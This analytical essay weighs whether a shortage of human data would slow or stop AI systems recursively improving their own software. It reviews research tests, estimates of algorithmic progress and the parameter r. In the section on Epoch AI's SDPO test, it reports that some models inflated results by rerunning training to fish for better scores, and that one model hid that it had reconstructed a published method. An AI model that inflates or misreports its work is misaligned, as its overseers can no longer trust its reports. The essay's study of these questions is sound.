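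Ordinary reinforcement learning marks an attempt only as right or wrong, so when a model's program crashes, the attempt scores zero and the error message goes unused. SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the message too. The model rereads its attempt alongside the error message, and training shifts its original predictions towards the ones it makes with that extra information. This provides feedback on every token of the attempt without a stronger teacher model. Davidson counts this kind of self-distillation among the promising ways to make AI learn from less data, so Epoch AI had chosen a target close to the discovery that would matter most for the question of how fast AI can improve itself.

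| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain, in effect no improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised in training | Highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised in training | Tried SDPO, gave it up after several failed experiments, and fell short |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Full text of the paper | Below SDPO's score |

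On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower. The 15% figure compares the methods at similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. GPT-6 Astra based its entry on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and didn't mention this in its write-up.

Sol and Fable 5 also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all of such a system's research, which reduces its value. Inflated results would also make the paradigm tax harder to overcome, because a company that trained its next model on write-ups like these would teach it false claims.

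Fable 5's attempt with the paper in its prompt bears most directly on Davidson's argument. The model only had to understand the method and make it work, and it still fell short, as Davidson would predict if one good write-up can't replace a large literature. But people often struggle to reproduce published results too, so a fairer comparison would give human researchers the same paper and chips. Astra's better score is hard to interpret because Astra is both newer and likely to have seen the paper in training.

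### Research without a score

In Epoch AI's test, the models could measure whether a method worked, but many research questions don't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional chip time to write a paper on each. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

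They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including fixing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also similar to those of the human authors.

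The agents made poor decisions about what to do with those ideas. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

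Feedback didn't help the agents much. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the same objections that the human graders did. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of going back to a better idea.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures on one of the questions, using different agent software.

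In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between engineering and judgement. They measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months. The models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

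When METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their weakness on such tasks is a lag rather than a fixed limit.

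The models that Kirgis and Epoch AI tested are no longer the strongest. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Judgement, sample efficiency or compute

The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, the general insight gained from each one, and the researcher's judgement about what to explore. Compute limits the number of experiments, and sample efficiency largely determines how much the researcher learns from each.

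Lack of compute is the weakest explanation for these failures. Both of Kirgis's agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see how much remained and had been encouraged to use it. In Epoch AI's test, both models used chip time on repeat runs they didn't expect to learn from, so more chips would have helped only if the models had used them better.

Poor judgement fits the Kirgis results much better, but it may itself result from poor sample efficiency, because judgement has to be learned. A doctoral student might learn to recognise promising projects after working on a handful, including some that failed. A model has read far more papers than any student, but published papers rarely describe the weeks researchers spent on ideas they abandoned. Davidson notes that there is plenty of data on coding and much less that demonstrates good research taste. If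 models need thousands of examples where a student needs five, they will look worst at the skills people seldom write down.

If this explanation is right, models' judgement would improve if companies recorded more of how good researchers work, or gave models many complete projects to practise on. If it didn't improve, the poor judgement would have another cause. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the two research tests, because each gave a model one or two long attempts and didn't measure whether it got better with practice.

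Epoch AI's EBR-bench, introduced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), tests learning from practice more directly. It uses a complex board game to test whether models improve by attempting a hard task repeatedly, and the results suggest that they struggle to do so. The Kirgis agents' response to their reviews looks like the same weakness, because they already had the information they needed.

### Automated search for better learning methods

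AI systems have done much better when a program can score every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour such as deception and flattery. The same model failed on both NeurIPS questions. Each experiment took about 30 minutes on one chip, and public benchmarks provided the scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

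This shows that a model with poor judgement can make up for it by trying many things, as long as each trial takes few resources and the score is reliable. It doesn't show that the model is the better researcher overall, because eight hours is a short time for a person to do research.

AI systems have also improved several algorithms used in AI. The examples below come from METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

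| AI system | What it improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A component that speeds up text generation at OpenAI | Over 15% more efficient |
| TTT-Discover | A chip routine used by the protein model AlphaFold | Over 15% better than the best human versions |
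| Hiverge's engine | Training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy | About 23% less time than the previous record |

All of these save compute or time, but none makes a model learn more from the same data. The AlphaEvolve result also shows that a large improvement to one part of training can have a small effect overall, since the routine it sped up accounted for only about 5% of training time.

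By August 2026, such discoveries had not visibly sped up progress in the field. METR looked at seven long-running public records of algorithmic efficiency, including training speed, file compression and chess software, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. On the best-known record for training a small language model quickly, AI systems had made five contributions, accounting for a fairly small share of the progress. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well AI does in individual demonstrations, and adds that companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

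*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) offers a possible explanation by dividing ideas into low-hanging and high-hanging ones. In the usual models of automated research, AI multiplies the output of human researchers or replaces them, and both speed up progress permanently. But if AI systems can reach only the low-hanging ideas, they will pick those quickly and then slow down. Muon, a different way of calculating how to adjust the parameters, was one of the high-hanging ideas on the language-model record. People found it in 2024, and it cut training time by 21% in one step.

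A more sample-efficient learning method could come from either group. Searching for one is easy to automate, because the loss on new text after training on a fixed collection is a reliable score. Small experiments also need little compute. The first Slowrun entry took six chip-hours, so the 3,000 chip-hours in Epoch AI's test would be enough for about 500 runs like it, but for only one run like the April record, which took 2,200. An automated search could therefore test many simple ideas but few that need a lot of compute, and people would still have to find out whether the best methods work in large models.

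Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, had agents search for training methods that reach a given loss in fewer steps, which saves data if every step uses the same amount of text. Newer models such as Fable 5 chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results better than older ones. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best all resembled published ones.

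Automated search may be enough for some progress, since it is good at combining known techniques and finding better settings, which is how people achieved much of the improvement in Slowrun. It is less promising for closing a gap of several thousandfold. So far, those techniques have had roughly the effect of multiplying the amount of training text by a fixed factor, and if Byrnes is right that the brain learns in a different way, the missing idea may be far from anything in the literature.

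Training models to have better research ideas can also make their ideas less varied. Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself* summarises an experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded a model for ideas that worked. At the start, 51 of its 128 proposals were one of two standard solutions, and by the 68th round of training, 119 were. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied the most successful ideas, did better and beat human experts on two small training tasks.

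AI systems don't have to find every big idea themselves while people still work alongside them. In June 2026, Anthropic's position was that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. People could supply the occasional new paradigm and leave the AI systems to develop it. This would work only if the systems could learn the new paradigm from a few people's notes, so the gap in sample efficiency would still matter, but human researchers could help make up for it.

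This division of labour already seems to speed up research considerably. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld has several plausible interpretations. A doubling is also well short of the tenfold contribution that Davidson associates with parity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a company's progress depends on its chips as well as its researchers, but they fit the other evidence that AI systems can help human researchers long before they can replace them.

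## Whether a data handicap slows the acceleration or stops it

AI systems can keep improving their own software at an accelerating rate only if better software speeds up research more than diminishing returns slow it down. Forecasters express this balance as a single number, r. A data handicap slows the acceleration if it leaves r unchanged, and stops it if it pushes r below 1.

### What r means

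r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As Epoch AI explains, r is 1 if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research. The amount they do each month is proportional to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The length of the next doubling then follows:

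1. Software efficiency doubles once cumulative effort has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last.
3. After a doubling, the AI systems supply effort twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the one before, and if r is 0.6, each takes 59% more. The table shows invented cases in which the first doubling would take 3 months without a handicap. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

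| Case | First doubling (months) | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, no handicap | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 19 months |
| r = 1.2, every step takes 50% longer | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 28 months |
| r = 1.2, handicap grows 12% with each doubling | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 months |
| r = 1.2, handicap grows 20% with each doubling | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 41 months |
| r = 0.6, no handicap | 3.0 | 19 | 192 | 43 years |

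The second and third cases take almost the same time over the first ten doublings, but the next ten would take 9 months with the constant 50% handicap and 30 months with the growing one.

With r at 1.2, the model predicts infinitely efficient software after about 27 months, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold software gain, or 20 doublings, might take a company from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts to 30 million much more capable ones, each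 thinking four times as fast as before.

### How quickly a handicap has to grow

If r is 1.2, the acceleration ends when the handicap grows by more than about 12% each time the software doubles in performance. That threshold is low, because the handicap would have to grow only a little over threefold in ten doublings, during which the software improves a thousandfold. The threshold depends heavily on r. It is 6.5% per doubling if r is 1.1 and 41% if r is 2, which is a 32-fold increase over ten doublings.

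A steadily growing handicap has the same effect as a lower r. For example, if the handicap grows by 20% per doubling, an r of 1.2 effectively falls to 0.91. Disagreement about whether the data handicap is constant is therefore also disagreement about r. Published estimates of r are too uncertain to settle it, since according to Epoch AI they range from below 1 to above 1.

Some handicaps add a fixed amount of time to each doubling. Suppose every doubling includes one month of work that AI systems can't speed up, such as recording people at work or waiting for a physical process. With r at 1.2, the first doubling takes 4 months and the tenth takes 2.1. All ten take 29 months, again close to the total with a constant 50% handicap. But no doubling can take less than a month, so progress approaches a steady pace of one doubling a month. At that pace, software would still improve about 4,000-fold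 each year.

### Davidson's case for a constant handicap

Davidson argues that the lack of human data would slow every step by roughly the same proportion. In an example from a footnote to his Forethought essay, AI systems would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. With a data handicap, these stages might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both take 50% longer, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

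Davidson starts from a company whose AI has already passed the human-quality ceiling, so it can't improve its data by copying better experts. The company improves its AI by one step, then by another. The lack of useful human data makes both steps harder, but Davidson sees no reason why it should hinder the second more than the first. He applies the same argument to the paradigm tax, since every new method starts without a large human literature. He expects that tax to disappear once AI systems can learn new methods well from material they generate themselves.

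Davidson also considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already include a small slowdown each year. Those slowdowns would end once AI passed the ceiling, so r would be higher afterwards than past trends suggest. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely, because extracting knowledge people already have is quite different from creating better data from nothing.

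Davidson thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion. If they did make it twice as long, ten doublings in the first case would take 38 months instead of 19. Progress would still accelerate, because the first doubling would take 6 months and the tenth about 2.

He shows that human data is missing at every step, but not that replacing it takes the same proportion of time at every step. That proportion could grow if useful practice tasks became longer. A model learns little from the final mark on a month-long research project, and more capable systems would need to practise on longer projects. If each attempt took twice as much work whenever software efficiency doubled, an attempt would always need the same amount of computing, while everything else needed less. Practice would then take up a growing share of the chips.

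One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that research judgement may fail to keep up. If the most useful methods keep changing, an AI researcher has to keep learning which experiments are promising, and it has few examples to learn from. The reader therefore thinks accelerating progress may be difficult or impossible until AI systems are about as sample-efficient as people. Davidson replies that AI systems could practise with a new technique across thousands of copies at once and read everything written about it, while no human can have ten years' experience with a brand-new technique. That would help with techniques the systems can test quickly, but less with judging ideas that take a large training run to test.

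Lambert, who works on open language models, expects losses to grow for a different reason. Copies of a model tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more copies produces more repetition. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 90% of a research project instant but the other 10% takes as long as before, the project is only ten times faster. Lambert thinks the slow part will include the judgement of a few top researchers, the running time of experiments and decisions about who gets the chips. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

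Amdahl's law describes the fixed-month case, in which steps get shorter and approach a minimum length. It doesn't by itself imply linear progress, because software that doubles once a month still grows exponentially. Lambert's conclusion holds only if the slow part lengthens from one generation to the next. He gives general reasons to expect this but no measurements. Some of his slow parts also involve human supervision, which automated research is supposed to remove.

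Reed's objection to Davidson, as Transformer reports it, also concerns work that takes calendar time. He imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that a company would first need months of such recordings, that its first attempt to train on them would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. A few delays like this would add years without slowing later steps. Such delays could stop the acceleration only if they recurred with almost every generation.

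The handicap might also shrink. Any improvement in sample efficiency during the explosion would make the next method easier to learn, and AI systems would have a strong incentive to look for such improvements. A constant handicap is therefore a reasonable middle guess. But when r is close to 1, even modest growth in the handicap would stop the acceleration.

### Whether past progress came from data or learning methods

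Forecasters estimate r from past progress, so their estimates apply to an explosion only if AI systems can keep making the same kinds of improvement. If most past gains came from better data, a data limit would affect the main source of progress.

The speed of past progress is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. Combining these scores with training compute, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Two other methods in the same work gave central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall. A 2024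 study by Ho and colleagues found a threefold fall.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 2.0 months |

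The highest figures are the least relevant to self-improvement. They measure how little compute a developer needs to match an existing capability, often by training on the output of stronger models, an option the leading company doesn't have. Epoch AI also warns that this kind of copying reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability without making more advanced ones reachable.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable models at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than a fifth of the compute for Grok 4, released in 2025. This is good evidence that software is improving quickly at a fixed scale. But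 "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much of the progress came from data and how much from learning methods.

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better learning methods account for only a small part of measured algorithmic progress. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and a correction to how developers set its size and training length, they have reduced training compute less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Networks that use only some of their parameters for each token contributed the most, perhaps threefold. He attributes the rest of the measured progress to better data, engineering that makes fuller use of particular chips, and methods whose benefits grow with scale.

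As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better engineering and 8-fold better data. He chose these factors as guesses that fit the total, and he acknowledges that he has never trained a language model. But the split is similar to the one in Patel and Han's experiment, where data accounted for a 12.0-fold saving and models for a 3.7-fold saving.

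Patel draws the same conclusion from how quickly competitors catch up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can obtain training data by questioning a public model, but they can't extract its training settings or design details that way. If those secrets were driving progress, he argues, catching up would take longer. This is some evidence for his view, though competitors can also learn methods from published papers and from each other's former employees. It also shows only that data helps followers copy a capability that someone else had to produce first.

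If data did supply most of the progress, the effect on r depends on whether data improvements become harder or run out. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the progress in Patel and Han's experiment came from data. Suppose r has been 1.2 and the same split applies:

- If every data improvement takes twice as much effort as before, r stays at 1.2 and progress still accelerates.
- If data improvements stop altogether, only the gains from learning methods remain, and r falls to about 0.4.
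- To keep r above 1, each doubling of effort has to bring at least three-quarters as many doublings from better data as it used to.

Davidson's constant handicap corresponds to the first possibility, which is plausible for practice tasks and worked solutions because AI systems can keep making new ones. The second possibility is more plausible for filtering web pages, because a fixed collection has only so many bad pages to remove. Filtering accounted for a large part of the improvement that Patel and Han measured.

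Patel and Han's experiment may exaggerate what a leading company would lose. They trained small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, and they suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering. They also found that the gains from better data and better models were mostly independent. An AI company could therefore still benefit from better learning methods if its data stopped improving, although it would progress more slowly.

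Byrnes thinks self-improvement could still bring sudden progress. He expects a different approach, one that needs little data and compute, to replace language models eventually. He also thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency for a given approach quite quickly. His account therefore counts more against an intelligence explosion that comes from improving today's models than against one that follows a new learning method.

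### Methods that need larger training runs

Some methods save more compute as training runs get bigger. In experiments described by Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the design many earlier language models used. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold, and nearly all of it would come from adopting the transformer and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

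Software progress was measured over a period when developers were also increasing their compute. If they had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the usual methods would still have recorded better software every year, because the transformer's advantage over the old design grew with the size of the runs. With a nearly fixed stock of chips, that advantage would stop growing.

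Davidson allows that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and the 19 months in the table would become 43 years. He says this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, although elsewhere he judges the obstacle probably small. He classes the obstacle as a shortage of compute because it would arise however much data a company had.

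Another correction would raise r. As Eth and Davidson observed, the usual estimates of r assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, the same research effort produced about 2.1 times as many doublings, so r should be about 2.1 times as high, which would roughly cancel a halving. Epoch AI's essay weighs both corrections and concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed before but still possible.

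The evidence for scale-dependent gains comes from small models. Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so applying their trend at 10²³ means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Anthropic also advanced the frontier in 2026 with runs smaller than Grok 4's, which it could not have done if models improved mainly because larger runs brought out the advantages of existing methods. Better data, reinforcement learning or new methods explain that advance better.

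But some research that looks like an efficiency gain was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. Patel and Han point out that many improvements in model design keep training stable, or stop it from running out of memory, as the number of chips grows. A company with a fixed number of chips gains less from further work of this kind, whether people or AI systems do it.

### How a shortage of data becomes a shortage of compute

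During a software intelligence explosion, companies couldn't keep multiplying their training data even if more were available. The number of chips is nearly fixed, and processing ten times as many tokens with the same model takes ten times the operations. Forethought therefore expects progress to come from learning more with the same compute and data. Running more experiments doesn't require more text either, because a company can use the same text in each one.

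But most ways to make up for missing data need extra compute, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. The extra compute may go to ensembles, reasoning at length about each training example, or practice attempts that mostly fail.

One guess is that companies spend about 20% of their compute on generating data. Suppose progress is proportional to the other 80%, which goes to experiments and running AI researchers. If data generation rose to 60% and stayed there, the compute left for everything else would halve, and each doubling would take twice as long as it otherwise would. That matches Davidson's upper estimate, and progress would still accelerate. With r at 1.2, the acceleration would end only if the share spent on data kept rising, to about 72% by the tenth doubling.

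Better software could also reduce the compute needed to generate data. If each doubling of software efficiency halved the compute needed for a given amount of data, the company could generate twice as much without using a larger share of its chips. For that share to reach 72% by the tenth doubling, the amount of data needed would have to grow about 2.3-fold per doubling. We don't know how the amount needed would change, so it is one of the more useful things for an AI company to measure.

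Shorter doubling times would also limit the compute available for each training run. In the first case in the table, the tenth doubling takes about a third as long as the first, so a run that has to finish within that time on the same chips can use only about a third of the operations. Forethought expects companies to reduce the compute in each run for this reason. Methods that save data by processing the same text many more times need more compute, so they would be hardest to use when progress was fastest.

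The simplest model may also overestimate what extra AI researchers can do with fixed chips. In a rough calculation about parity, Forethought attributes half of research progress to intellectual work and half to compute. If that split held throughout the explosion, twice as many AI researchers would produce only about 1.4 times as much research. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 2. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, even with no data handicap.

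That version is probably too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the operations needed for many experiments. But this reduction may not apply to experiments on the company's largest models, which use all the compute available for a run however efficient the software becomes. A data handicap would be especially harmful here, because generating practice material would use chips that the experiments need.

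Some ways to learn from less data need little extra compute. Today's models often take hundreds or thousands of steps before they receive a reward. Feedback on each intermediate step would let them learn more from the same attempt. Davidson thinks this could greatly increase the amount of useful data, but only once. A more sample-efficient learning algorithm that needed no more compute would help far more.

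### How much AI is speeding up research now

METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic provides the most detailed estimate of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the study, which included internal performance data, staffing figures and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's central estimate is a doubling on well-defined tasks. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

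A doubling is close to what Davidson expects around parity. Because he attributes only half of progress to intellectual work, a tenfold increase in that work would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. But current models still do badly at open-ended research, so a doubling doesn't imply that Anthropic has reached parity. AI assistance may produce a doubling sooner than he expected, or the benchmarks may overstate the gain because they mostly contain tasks with clear answers.

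Lorica notes other limits of the study. Anthropic gave METR only restricted access to its unreleased models and internal systems. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also started falling faster, from about 0.022 a year until February 2026 to 0.156 a year since. These figures don't show whether AI assistance, better data or larger models caused the improvement, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss excludes all gains from reinforcement learning.

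None of these figures measures r. The companies are still adding chips and employing human researchers, so AI assistance could speed up progress even if r were below 1. Estimating r would require knowing how much research effort went into successive improvements while compute stayed nearly constant. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year gives some support to those who expect an explosion, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the number of chips were fixed.

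Some commentators nevertheless extrapolate from the recent pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz also writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He puts the current pace several months ahead of "AI 2027", a scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion, and says METR's report led many people to shorten their timelines. Both extrapolations are based on the same report about a single company, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that a data handicap will be small.

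## Learning other jobs after AI research is automated

An AI system that was superhuman at AI research would not automatically know how to run a hospital ward or negotiate the sale of a company. Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or so assume that it, or a successor it designed, would learn such jobs quickly. Reed thinks this would take much longer, mainly because the AI would lack data.

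### Reed's argument

Reed thinks current models get good at what they practise, so a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being far from able to practise law. He points to Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building a training environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. If skills transferred easily between tasks, companies wouldn't have to spend a week adding each one.

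For most jobs, an AI can train on written descriptions, commentary and advice, but there are few records of the work itself. Code is the main exception, because the work programmers produce is text. Reed compares training a model on writing about a job to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He gives the example of Dominion, a tabletop game with plenty of strategy advice online, which Claude writes about well but doesn't play especially well.

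Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't fix this, since even a vastly more efficient learner can't learn from zero examples. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He says most jobs are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

But that guess assumes AI will keep learning as inefficiently as it does today. A person can become a good programmer in several thousand hours with some books and a computer, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less specially made material.

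A company could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that an AI system could mark its own work at a job it doesn't yet understand. He also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some of the information doesn't exist anywhere. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so nobody can simulate their response to a new product before it goes on sale. This is true, but human managers don't have that information in advance either. Its absence would stop an AI system from perfecting a business inside a data centre, but not from learning the business as fast as a capable newcomer.

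Reed concludes that an isolated system would get better at passing its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

### Code that passes the tests

Reed supports this last step with an example from programming. He writes that project maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

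In the original study, by METR (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of another 47 changes, which people had written and the projects had accepted years before. METR therefore treated a 68% approval rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automatic grader did, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

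So a test score can greatly overstate useful skill, as Reed says. But he goes too far in claiming that AI developers can raise the scores without getting maintainers to accept more of the code. The acceptance rate rose a lot between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It barely rose with the next model, Claude Opus 4, although more of that model's changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. METR found only weak evidence that the acceptance rate was growing more slowly than test scores. It also cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

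An AI company's own engineers can catch this kind of gap in code, but it has no such experts in-house for most other jobs.

### Whether a learning algorithm would transfer

In his Forethought essay, Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer badly from one field to another. He doesn't expect the network that automates AI research to do everyone else's job. He expects it to invent a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm, and argues that learning algorithms transfer well:

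- AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go.
- Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.
- The human brain evolved to help people hunt on the savannah, and people use it for string theory.

The first two examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument also requires it to work there with little data. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of practice games for each game it learned. The transformer didn't remove the need for robot data either. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google made RT-2, a robot-control model, by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The examples are also all successes, chosen with hindsight.

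The brain is a better example because people do learn unfamiliar subjects from little data. But people also invented writing, accounting and mathematics, and kept the versions that other people could learn. Modern jobs therefore suit human brains, but may not suit a new algorithm as well. The direction of transfer also matters, because brains evolved in the physical world and later coped with abstract work, while an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer from abstract work to physical work.

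Reed raises a related problem. Researchers have to compare candidate algorithms on a varied set of real problems, as evolution did, to find one that keeps learning on the job. Davidson replies that evolution never optimised directly for transfer, whereas a company can measure it and keep improving it. Researchers could develop an algorithm on mathematics and code, then test how well it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government computer system, and finally try a few real-world tasks. This is a sensible plan for office work, much of which already happens on a computer, but moving to real-world tasks is a much bigger step for nursing or plumbing.

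Davidson is unsure that training from scratch will become as sample-efficient as human learning. He also counts on synthetic data and on models learning from much richer notes, made up of internal "thoughts" instead of words.

### Recording a thousand people at work

Davidson and Reed both think AI systems would need data from real workplaces, but they disagree about how long it would take to collect. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. Four months of recording would give 333 years of experience per job (1,000 × 4/12), or about 640,000 working hours.

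That is 33 times as much experience as someone has after ten years in a job, so a learner could be 33 times less sample-efficient than a person and still have enough experience. By most of the crude counts, current models are less sample-efficient than people by a much larger factor, so the estimate holds only if the new algorithm is developed first. The robot demonstrations that Patel considers insufficient already total millions of hours.

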